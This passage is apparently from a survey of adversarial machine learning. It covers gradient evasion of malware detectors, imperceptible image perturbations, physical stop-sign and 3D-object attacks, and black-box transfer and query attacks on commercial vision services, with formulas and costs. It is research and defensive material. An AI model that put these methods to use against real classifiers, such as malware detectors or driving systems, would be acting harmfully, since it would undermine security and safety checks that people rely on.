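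The attack produced lists of keyword counts, which are easy to turn into a working file because an attacker who needs more /Comment keywords can insert comments. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that this can be hard with other features, such as the frequencies of short byte sequences, because there may be no real file that matches the list gradient descent produces. Biggio and Roli report that Šrndić and Laskov later used the attack and found that PDF detectors with non-linear classifiers were vulnerable after all.

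Han and Rubinstein (2017) found in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* that a flat score can also protect a classifier with an RBF kernel. A legitimate example 3 units away has a kernel value of 0.011 if $\gamma$ is 0.5, but only about $3 \times 10^{-20}$ if $\gamma$ is 5. With the larger $\gamma$, the descent pushes a sample away from the malicious examples but pulls it almost not at all towards the legitimate ones. Han and Rubinstein trained two RBF classifiers on the same toy data, with $\gamma$ at 100 and at 10,000, and both classified all the test points correctly. Two attack points that crossed the first classifier's boundary either drifted away from the second's or took far more steps to reach it. On digits and spam, a small decrease in $\gamma$ could suddenly make the attack much more successful. They recommend choosing $\gamma$ with this in mind.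 Doing so greatly hinders a plain gradient attacker, but the malware experiment gives reason to doubt that it would stop an attacker who searches differently.

### Images that look unchanged

Deep neural networks stack many layers, each transforming the output of the one before. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet won a major contest in recognising objects in ImageNet photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues set out to understand what such networks learn. According to Biggio and Roli, they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its classification, and expected that change to affect the background or the object's shape.

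For an image $x$ and a wrong class $l$, they looked for a small perturbation $r$ by minimising

$$c\,\lvert r\rvert + \text{loss}(x + r,\; l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le x + r \le 1 \text{ in every pixel}$$

The loss is low when the network assigns the altered image to class $l$, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily changes to the image are penalised. The attack used L-BFGS, an optimisation method that uses gradients and an estimate of the curvature, and tried different values of $c$ to keep the perturbation small.

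The changes were almost invisible. AlexNet classified altered photographs of a school bus and other subjects as ostriches. Across 64 such images, the typical change was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file.

Random changes are far less effective at fooling the networks. On handwritten digits, the networks misclassified every adversarial example made for them, but recognised 51% of images covered in random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" throughout the input space, each so improbable that random sampling almost never finds one. They also found that an image made for one network often fooled another, which would be surprising if each network had its own accidental pockets.

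### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation, which starts from a linear classifier. Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker adds $\varepsilon$ to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts it from every pixel with a negative weight. If there are $n$ pixels and the average size of a weight is $m$, the score rises by

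$$\varepsilon\, m\, n$$

For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and a change of 0.1 per pixel, that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 784 = 7.84. A logistic classifier turns a score into a probability, and a rise from −3.92 to 3.92 takes that probability from 2% to 98%. On an image of four pixels, the same change per pixel would move the score by only 0.04. The limit on each pixel stays the same as images get larger, but the number of small pushes grows. (The total grows less if the average weight shrinks as pixels are added.)

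The same arithmetic explains why random noise is mostly harmless. If a coin flip decides the sign of each change, most of the effects cancel. With weights all of size 0.1, the typical movement is 0.01 × √784 = 0.28, which is 28 times smaller than the attacker's 7.84.

The best attack also depends on the type of budget. The PDF experiment limited the total number of additions, so the best attack on a linear classifier used them all on the keyword whose weight helped the attacker most. Here the limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker loses nothing by changing all of them.

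A deep network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is close enough to be vulnerable in the same way. Engineers build networks from components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. The attacker can therefore treat the loss $J$ as a straight slope around the image and use its gradient in place of the weights:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

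Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct class. This is the fast gradient sign method, which raises the loss on the correct class with only one gradient calculation, whereas L-BFGS requires a long optimisation for each image. In the best-known demonstration, a change equal to the smallest step in an 8-bit image made the deep network GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon.

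For a truly linear classifier the method is exact. A logistic classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% was wrong on 99% of the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested classifiers with more classes:

| Classifier | Data | Change per pixel | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
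| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A change of 0.25 per pixel is easy to see, but MNIST digits remain readable because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper.

The RBF network, the least linear of the four, fits the explanation well. It still made many mistakes, but its confidence in them was close to zero, compared with 60.6% on ordinary images. But RBF networks generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues couldn't train deeper versions that both resisted attack and fitted the training data. A single gradient step is also a weak test of a model whose score may be flat.

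"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested whether adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets by taking one image of a 4 and varying $\varepsilon$ along the direction of the attack. The model's scores for the ten digits changed almost linearly with $\varepsilon$, and the wrong classifications persisted over long, unbroken ranges of $\varepsilon$. If the direction matters more than the exact point, then random noise usually fails to fool the model because it rarely lines up with the gradient, even though adversarial examples are plentiful.

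That is strong evidence against tiny pockets, but it doesn't prove that linearity is the main cause. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption more directly. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined at creases, and the paper reports a method for finding every crease along a line between two inputs. If the linear account were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. The paper found that they lay on different pieces, and that the line between them crossed more creases than a line in a random direction did. A score can keep rising across many creases, so the fast gradient sign method can work even where its assumption of linearity fails. The arithmetic shows that linearity in many dimensions is enough to make a classifier vulnerable, but deep networks may have other weaknesses too.

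### Turtles and stop signs

These attacks change the model's digital input. Someone who wants to fool a model through a camera has to change a physical object instead, and cannot control the angle, distance or light. By 2016 researchers had shown that some adversarial images still worked when printed and photographed almost straight on with a phone, but other researchers soon found that changes in viewpoint often destroyed the effect.

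Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the variation in the optimisation. Instead of attacking one image, they look for a surface pattern $x'$ that works on average over many random views:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\bigl[\log P(y^* \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\bigr]$$

Each $t$ is one way of viewing the object, drawn from a distribution $T$ of rotations, distances, lighting conditions, camera noise and printing errors. The first term rewards classifying that view as the chosen class $y^*$, and the second penalises visible differences from the original pattern $x$. At each step, the attacker renders a batch of 40 views and follows the average gradient. This is possible because, for a fixed view, every pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of pixels in the surface pattern plus a constant,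 so the gradient can be passed back from the picture to the pattern.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern meant to make Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, classify it as a rifle. Across 100 photographs taken while walking around the turtle, the model classified it as a rifle in 82%, as another wrong object in 16% and as a turtle in only 2%. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was classified that way in 59% of photographs and as another wrong object in 31%. The model classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Athalye and colleagues had full access to the model, and they note that fooling it from a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the pattern.

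In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a stop sign to make a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. They optimised the stickers over real photographs and simulated variations, confined them to patches that looked like graffiti, and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. In the laboratory, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. On the road, they filmed it with a phone mounted on a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving straight towards it at up to 20 miles per hour.

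| Classifier trained on | Laboratory images | Frames from the moving car | Random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| US signs | 100% | 84.8% | 70% |
| German signs, with US stop signs | 80% | 87.5% | 60% |

The figures are the share of images that the classifier labeled as the speed limit the attackers had chosen. In the first two tests, Eykholt and colleagues cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it in the way the attack was designed for. In the last column, a program cropped the pictures at random, keeping most of the sign in view. The attack then produced the chosen speed limit less often, although the classifiers still misread the stop sign in 90% and 100% of cases. Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers and knew all their weights. A car must also find the sign in the scene before it can classify it.

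Attacks on traffic signs succeeded much less often in later tests on production cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published methods for hiding signs, including the one used to make the stickers, on four commercial car models. They had no access to the cars' software, so they optimised the patterns on publicly available surrogate models. Of 30 combinations of sign, method, surrogate and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

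A likely reason is that commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide the sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. If an attack worked 85% of the time and the system had 20 independent chances to detect the sign, the sign would stay hidden throughout only about 4% of the time. Real frames are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection may be enough. Wang and colleagues also found that one attack could reliably disable a particular function in one of the systems, so the low average does not make every car safe.

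An attack's success against a single component is therefore a poor guide to its danger on the road, which can be lower or higher. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes an attack that made an object detector miss more than 70% of its targets but did not affect the complete driving system. It also describes an attack in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a camouflage film on a 1:18 scale model car succeeded in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the type of network.

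### Which came first

Biggio and colleagues presented their attack at a European machine learning conference in September 2013, about three months before Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper online on 21 December. The earlier work included small neural networks, but Szegedy and colleagues were the first to show the effect in deep image networks, with changes that people could not see. They also introduced the name "adversarial examples". Dalvi, Lowd and their colleagues had evaded linear spam filters even earlier, in 2004 and 2005.

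Biggio and Roli describe the two papers as a parallel discovery from different starting points. The Cagliari group wanted to know how far an attacker could get, so they limited the size of the change and pushed the score as low as possible within that limit. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know how sensitive a network was, so they chose a wrong class and looked for a small change that would produce it. Biggio and Roli argue that many researchers then mistakenly treated a small change as part of the definition of an adversarial example, although a real attacker would make the largest change allowed. They recommend measuring a classifier's accuracy at increasing limits, because one model may do better against small changes and another against large ones.

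For a while the two groups worked separately. The 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues cites none of the work on spam or malware. The separation was breaking down by 2017, when Athalye and colleagues credited Szegedy's and Biggio's papers together in their opening sentence. The Cagliari group moved on to deep networks and attacked the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid robot, by altering a picture of laundry detergent until the system classified it as a cup. Biggio and Roli complained in 2018 that newcomers were still dating the field from 2014 and rediscovering old methods, including the repeated gradient steps with projection used in the 2013 attack.

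## 2013 to 2018: attacks that transfer from one model to another

Most of the evasion attacks on images assumed that the attacker could read the target's weights. Someone who wants to fool a commercial service usually sees only its answers, but can still train a surrogate model for the same task, attack it with any white-box method and send the resulting adversarial examples to the target. This often works because of transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues noticed it in 2013, even between networks trained on separate parts of the same data, and Biggio and colleagues relied on it when they used a surrogate to evade PDF malware detectors.

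### Letting the target label the data

A deep network of that period learned from tens of thousands of labelled images, which an outsider may not have. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, got the labels from the target itself:

1. Collect a small set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Send them to the target and record the class it returns for each.
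3. Train the surrogate on these inputs and classes.
4. For every input $x$ in the set, add a new one, $x + \lambda\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x F_c(x))$, where $F_c$ is the surrogate's score for the class $c$ that the target gave to $x$.
5. Go back to step 2 with the larger set, and repeat a few times.

Step 4 doubles the set in each round. It places the new inputs along the directions in which the surrogate's output changes fastest, because the attacker needs more labels there to trace the target's boundary. The researchers first tried adding random noise to the inputs, but surrogates trained that way failed to learn.

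The researchers tested the method on MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks for customers over the internet. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and 36 hours later had a network that was 94.97% accurate, which they could query but not inspect. One surrogate started from 150 MNIST images that the network had not trained on. The other started from 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, which six rounds of doubling turned into 6,400. The surrogates were only 81% and 67% accurate. But when the researchers used them to alter 10,000 test images by 0.3 per pixel (on a scale of 0 to 1), MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the images made with the first surrogate and 78.72% of those made with the second.

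A surrogate therefore doesn't have to be accurate, as long as its decision boundaries are close to the target's. In a similar test on traffic signs, the least accurate of three surrogates produced examples that transferred at least as well as those of the other two. A surrogate's internal design mattered only moderately. In tests against a digit classifier that the researchers trained themselves, some surrogates had convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. Their examples transferred 61% to 76% of the time, compared with 43% to 54% for surrogates without such layers.

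The MetaMind network was the researchers' own model, running on the company's servers, so the experiment did not break a product that anyone relied on. A change of 0.3 per pixel is also easy to see.

### From one kind of model to another

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes transfer between models of the same kind, between different kinds of model, and between different tasks, for example from a network that outlines objects to one that detects them. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) measured the first two on MNIST. They used neural networks, SVMs, logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities), decision trees (which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to single pixels) and nearest-neighbour classifiers (which give an image the class of the most similar training image).

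To measure transfer between models of the same kind, they trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. More than 94% of the adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models, and at least 49% transferred between neural networks. The rates were lower for the other three kinds of model.

Across different kinds of model, the decision tree did worst, misclassifying between 47% and 89% of the examples, depending on which model the attacker had used. A tree has no gradient to follow, but again this gave no protection. The neural network did best, with rates between 1% and 38%. A vote among all five models misclassified up to 44%. These comparisons are a little uneven because the attack designed for decision trees changed the images only about a tenth as much as the other attacks did. This puts the examples made with a tree at a disadvantage.

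Papernot and colleagues then trained digit classifiers on Amazon's and Google's machine learning services. They attacked these classifiers through surrogates, using only the labels that the services returned. Each surrogate started from 100 images, and the attack again changed every pixel by 0.3. The figures are the share of altered images that each service misclassified.

| Surrogate | Queries | Amazon | Google |
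|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| Neural network | 800 | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| Logistic regression | 2,000 | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| Neural network | 2,000 | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43% | 92.05% |
| Neural network | 6,400 | 96.78% | 97.17% |

The rows with 2,000 queries use a version of the method that makes fewer queries. After three doublings produce 800 images, the attacker extends only 400 randomly chosen ones in each of three further rounds, and reverses the direction of the added step every few rounds. The researchers later found in Amazon's documentation that its service used logistic regression, which explains why a logistic regression surrogate did so well against it after only 800 queries. They could not find out what Google used.

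Both services misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits, so some of these errors would have happened anyway. Other studies exclude inputs that were misclassified before they were altered. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the transfer rate as the share of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. Because studies measure transfer differently, their figures are not always comparable.

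### Choosing the wrong answer

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) moved from MNIST, which has ten classes and simple images, to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They tested transfer between five well-known networks on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. They also distinguished untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong class, from targeted attacks, which aim for a particular one.

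Untargeted examples transferred well. With a typical change of about 23 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, networks the attacker had not used classified only 5% to 39% of the images correctly. With random noise of about the same size, every network classified at least 66% correctly. Targeted examples hardly transferred. They nearly always produced the chosen class on the network they were made for, but did so in only 0% to 4% of cases on the other networks, and larger changes did not help. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that the distinction between targeted and untargeted examples disappears for a spam filter or malware detector, because a classifier with two classes has only one possible wrong answer.

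How well untargeted attacks transferred depended heavily on the size of the change. Perturbations of about 1.2 on the same pixel scale always fooled the network they were made for, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of those images correctly. An attacker who uses the smallest change that fools the surrogate is therefore unlikely to fool the target.

To make the target class transfer, Liu and colleagues attacked four networks at once, searching for an image to which the networks' averaged probabilities assigned the chosen class. They reasoned that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. A fifth network, held out of the search, assigned the chosen class to 11% to 46% of the images, depending on which network they held out. These targeted attacks used changes of about 30 on the pixel scale. Untargeted attacks used smaller changes, of about 17, and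 the held-out network classified at most 6% of those images correctly. According to Gu and colleagues, later methods improve transfer from a single surrogate by randomly resizing and padding the image during the attack.

They also sent their images to Clarifai, a company that sold image recognition. They knew nothing about its model or training data, its labels differed from ImageNet's, and they had not used its answers to train a surrogate. Of the targeted images made with four surrogate networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the true subject, and 18% received labels close to the chosen class. With one surrogate, the figures were 57% and 2%. A photograph of a rose hip, altered so that the surrogates would classify it as a stupa (a Buddhist monument), received the labels "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". The percentages are approximate because the researchers judged by eye which labels counted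 as close. This was a harder test than the ones on Amazon and Google, where the attackers had supplied the training data.

### Attacks without a surrogate

An attacker can also work on the target directly, without relying on transfer. *ZOO* (2017) describes an attack that estimates the target's gradient from its scores, much as one can find a word's weight in the toy spam filter by submitting the word and seeing how the score changes. The attack did better than one using a surrogate, but a photograph contains hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and probing them separately can take millions of queries.

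Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cut the number by probing all the pixels together. They add a random noise pattern $u_i$ to the image, subtract the same pattern from it, and compare the target's probabilities $P$ for the class they want. Averaging over $n$ patterns gives an estimate of the gradient:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[P(x+\sigma u_i) - P(x-\sigma u_i)\bigr]\,u_i$$

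The constant $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The estimate adds patterns that raise the probability and subtracts those that lower it. The attacker then takes an ordinary gradient step and repeats the process.

If the service reveals only its top class, the target class has no visible probability at first. The attacker therefore starts from a photograph of the target class and gradually blends in the original, keeping the target class on top. If the service also hides the probability, the attacker adds random noise to many copies of the image and uses the share that keep the target class as a substitute. The researchers ran targeted attacks on an ImageNet network, with changes of at most 0.05 per pixel:

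| What the target returns | Success rate | Median queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a Clarifai service that charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, attacking one image would cost about $22 if the service returned full probabilities and about $6,500 if it returned only the top class. They also carried out a targeted attack on Google's Cloud Vision service, which returns only a few classes with scores that are not probabilities.

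*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes the Boundary Attack, which also needs only the target's top class. It starts from an image that the target already misclassifies and takes small random steps towards the original, keeping each step only if the target still errs. Lowd and Meek's spammer worked in much the same way in 2005. The Boundary Attack found perturbations about as small as those of attacks with full access to the gradient, but it needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge against one ImageNet network, though far fewer were enough to make the change hard to see. The attack was harder on two Clarifai models, which recognise brands and celebrities, and sometimes left slightly noticeable noise.

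Brendel and colleagues point out that surrogates trained on a target's answers had worked on simple data such as MNIST, but nobody had shown that the method scaled to more complex natural images. Where a surrogate does work, the attack needs far fewer queries. The 800 queries to Amazon were enough to produce 10,000 adversarial images, whereas a query-only attacker has to start again with each new image. Anyone monitoring the service would also notice a million variations on one photograph more easily than 800 varied digits.

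### How many directions work

By 2017 it was clear that adversarial examples often transfer, but the explanations seemed to conflict. In their first paper, Papernot and colleagues had suggested that a surrogate and its target have similar gradients. If two models' gradients have the same sign at every pixel, the fast gradient sign method produces the same perturbation for both. On MNIST, a statistical test firmly rejected the hypothesis that the signs were independent, and they agreed most often near the centre of the image, where the digit is. On ImageNet, however, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular. They also plotted how the five networks classified a plane of altered images around one photograph of an anemone fish, and found that the decision boundaries in that plane lined up well. The two findings are compatible because a gradient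 describes the slope only at the photograph itself, whereas the position of the boundary depends on how the network's output changes all the way from the photograph to the boundary.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how much two models' vulnerabilities overlap. A gradient attack finds one direction in which a small change to an input causes an error. The researchers counted how many independent directions cause an error for the same input, reasoning that two models are more likely to share some of these directions if each has many.

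Suppose the attacker's perturbation $r$ can have a length of at most $\varepsilon$, and the loss must rise by at least $\gamma$ to cause an error. Length here means ordinary straight-line distance. For a small change, the loss rises by approximately $r \cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss. The attacker therefore needs

$$r \cdot g \ge \gamma \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert r\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

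Moving straight along the gradient raises the loss by $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$, the most that is possible. If that is more than $\gamma$, the attacker has room to spare and can use directions that only partly follow the gradient. To see how much room, write $r = \varepsilon u$, where $u$ has a length of at most 1. Dividing the requirement by $\varepsilon$ gives $u \cdot g \ge \gamma/\varepsilon$, which is the same as

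$$u \cdot g \ge a\,\lVert g\rVert \quad \text{with} \quad a = \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

The number $a$ is the fraction of the largest possible rise that the attacker actually needs. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, which would give an attacker with a smaller budget more directions.) The lemma gives the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions that all meet the requirement, for an input with $d$ dimensions and $a$ between 0 and 1:

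$$k = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{1}{a^2} \right\rfloor,\; d\right)$$

The brackets mean rounding down. To find the upper limit, we split the gradient into its components along the $k$ directions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of these components add up to at most $\lVert g\rVert^2$. Each square is at least $a^2\lVert g\rVert^2$, so $k a^2$ cannot exceed 1. We can reach the limit by rotating $k$ perpendicular directions together until the gradient lies along their diagonal. The cosine of the angle between each direction and the gradient is then $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is at least $a$.

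For example, suppose the gradient has length 2, the budget is 5 and the loss must rise by 2. Then $a = 2/(5 \times 2) = 0.2$, and the attacker has $1/0.04 = 25$ perpendicular directions, each of which raises the loss a fifth as fast as the gradient direction. Doubling the budget to 10 halves $a$ and gives 100 directions. If the attacker needs the largest possible rise, $a$ is 1 and only the gradient direction works.

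The lemma relies on a linear approximation of the loss, so Tramèr and colleagues tested each direction on the actual networks. They repeated this for several values of $\gamma$ and kept the value that gave the most successful directions. They used MNIST and a budget of 5, equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by about 0.18. For each pair of networks, they found the directions on one (the source) and tested them on the other (the target). They also tested random perturbations of length 5 that combined these directions. The first two columns of numbers are averages per image.

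| Pair of networks | Directions found on source | Directions that transfer | Random combinations that fool source | Random combinations that fool target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

For the most vulnerable images, the source network had more than 200 such directions. The random combinations succeeded, which indicates that the directions enclose a solid region of errors. This is further evidence against the "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues had proposed.

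The fully connected networks shared more than half of their 44 directions. Two sets of 44 directions chosen at random among 784 dimensions would almost certainly have none in common, so the networks must have learned related boundaries. The convolutional networks shared far fewer directions.

The researchers ran a similar test on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps for malware detection, reduced to 1,000 yes-or-no features. They looked for separate groups of up to ten features that would change an app's classification if reversed. They found an average of 42 such groups per app, of which 22 transferred, but did not check whether the altered apps would still run.

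### How close the boundaries are

Tramèr and colleagues measured the models' decision boundaries by moving away from each test image in a straight line, in steps of 0.05, until a model's classification changed. Doing this with two models along the same line gives the distance to each boundary and the gap between them. They used lines towards the nearest test image of another class, lines that followed an attack on the source model, and lines towards a random input that the source model put in another class.

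For two neural networks trained on MNIST, the source model's decision boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the direction of the attack, and the gap between it and the target's boundary was 0.32. Crossing both takes a perturbation of length about 1.96. A perturbation of length 5 goes well past both boundaries, so it transfers. One that stops just past the first may land in the gap and fool only the source. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding on ImageNet that the smallest perturbations rarely transferred. The MNIST figures are averages, and the gap will be larger for some images.

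The models' boundaries were also close together in the other two directions. For instance, a logistic regression model's boundary was about 4 away in the direction of another digit, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from it. The main exception was when an SVM was the source. The gaps in the direction of the attack were then much larger, probably because of the way the SVM combined ten two-class classifiers into one. Adversarial training, an early defence, moved the boundary too little to stop transfer in this test.

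Similar boundaries cannot be the whole explanation. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), Wu, Zhu and colleagues tested a DenseNet and a VGG network, two ImageNet networks of different designs. Of the examples made for the DenseNet, 58.7% fooled the VGG network, but only 15.9% of those made for the VGG network fooled the DenseNet. Wu and colleagues argue that similarity is symmetric, so it cannot explain this difference. This is a strong objection to the general claim that two boundaries are alike, but a weaker one to the MNIST measurements by Tramèr and colleagues. They measured the gap between boundaries along a line that depends on which model is the source, so the gap can change when the two models swap roles. Wu and colleagues also found that examples made with deeper networks tended to transfer less well, which they could not fully explain.

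### A perturbation that needs no model

If similar models share their weaknesses, an attacker might find those weaknesses from the data alone, without using a model. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on 3s and 7s from MNIST. They averaged all the 3s and all the 7s, then used the difference between the two average images to shift every digit a distance of 4 towards the other class. Some of the shifted images show a faint trace of the other digit, but the correct class is still obvious.

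Their theorem gives conditions under which this shift fools a model. It covers classifiers of the form

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$$

where $\phi$ turns the input into features and a linear classifier with weights $w$ then separates the classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. In a linear model, $\phi(x)$ is the image itself. In a quadratic model it also contains products of pairs of pixels, and in a neural network it is the output of all the layers except the last.

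Let $\delta_\phi$ be half the difference between the class averages, measured in features. The first condition is that $w$ points roughly the same way as $\delta_\phi$. More exactly, the cosine $\Delta$ of the angle between them must be much larger than the model's error rate. The second condition concerns what happens to the features when the attacker adds the shift $r$ to the image. One can split their movement into a part along $\delta_\phi$ and a sideways part along $\delta_\phi^{\perp}$, a vector perpendicular to $\delta_\phi$ and equally long:

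$$\phi(x+r) - \phi(x) = \alpha\,\delta_\phi + \beta\,\delta_\phi^{\perp}$$

The condition is that, on average over the data,

$$\mathbb{E}[-y\alpha] \ge 1 + \frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lvert\beta\rvert$$

$-y\alpha$ measures movement towards the other class. A value of 1 moves an average member of a class to the midpoint between the two classes, roughly where the boundary is. The last term accounts for the worst case, in which the sideways movement pushes the score back. If both conditions hold, the shifted inputs fool the model with non-zero probability. This guarantee is weak because it does not specify how many errors occur.

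The proof also mistakenly assumes that when $w$ is scaled to length 1, its sideways component is at most $1-\Delta$. By Pythagoras's theorem, it can be as large as $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$. The factor in front of $\mathbb{E}\lvert\beta\rvert$ should therefore be $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}/\Delta$, which makes the condition harder to meet. The last column of the next table uses the published condition. The accuracy figures are measurements and do not depend on it.

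| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | $\Delta$ | Meets the published condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | no |

The shift left the first three models no better than guessing, which would be right about 50% of the time, and the convolutional network gave about a quarter fewer correct answers. In a version for all ten digits, with a change of 0.3 per pixel, accuracy fell to a range from 2% for the linear model to 66% for the convolutional network. On DREBIN, a linear model and a neural network both started with over 94% accuracy. Reversing an average of fewer than ten of the 1,000 features reduced this to 65% for the linear model and 72% for the neural network.

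For linear and quadratic models, $\phi$ is fixed in advance, so the argument covers more than the two models in the experiment. The researchers found that every such model whose weights were not aligned with the class averages was inaccurate on this task. They concluded that any accurate linear classifier and any accurate quadratic classifier of 3s and 7s will share adversarial examples. A neural network learns its own $\phi$, so the argument must be checked separately for each network.

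### Two vulnerable models that do not fool each other

Despite these results, transfer is not inevitable. Tramèr and colleagues gave a counter-example in which two accurate models are both vulnerable, but an attack on one does not work on the other. A defender might therefore be able to stop transferred attacks without also stopping attackers who know the model's weights.

The researchers started with a linear and a quadratic model for telling 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then set two pixels at the centre of each image to positive or negative values, with opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. This pattern is called exclusive or (XOR).

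The product of the two pixels identifies the digit perfectly because it is negative for a 3 and positive for a 7. A quadratic model can use this product, but a linear model can only add up weighted pixels. Neither pixel helps on its own, so the linear model ignores both and still relies on the shape of the digit.

Both models were still easy to fool after training on this data, but by different attacks. An ordinary gradient attack on the digit's shape fooled the linear model but not the quadratic one. Flipping the sign of one central pixel fooled the quadratic model, because it flips the sign of the two pixels' product, but had no effect on the linear model. (The paper describes flipping both pixels, but that would leave the product unchanged.) An attacker has to combine the two changes to fool both models.

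The paper concludes that transfer is not an inherent property of vulnerable models, and that it may be possible to block transferred attacks on at least some kinds of model without making those models robust to direct attack. Whether this helps in practice depends on the data. The researchers added the XOR pattern themselves and left open whether any real dataset contains something similar. On the unaltered digits, attacks transferred in both directions between the same two kinds of model.

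The positive findings also come from small problems. MNIST images are tiny, and the DREBIN data kept only 1,000 of about 500,000 features. The often-quoted figure of 25 shared dimensions applies to fully connected networks on MNIST. Convolutional networks, which are much closer to those used for photographs, shared only about two dimensions on the same dataset. The nearest equivalent for ImageNet in these years was Liu and colleagues' picture of the boundaries around a single photograph. Wu and colleagues' lopsided results also came from ImageNet. It is well established that untargeted attacks transfer between large image networks, but the evidence for the geometric explanation comes mostly from handwritten digits.

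Even if models shared no weaknesses, a target would be safe only from attackers whose surrogate model had learned something different from it. Tramèr and colleagues note that an attacker who can query the target enough to build a close copy can attack the copy directly, and whatever fools the copy will also fool the original.

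## 2014 to 2026: defences and the attacks that tested them

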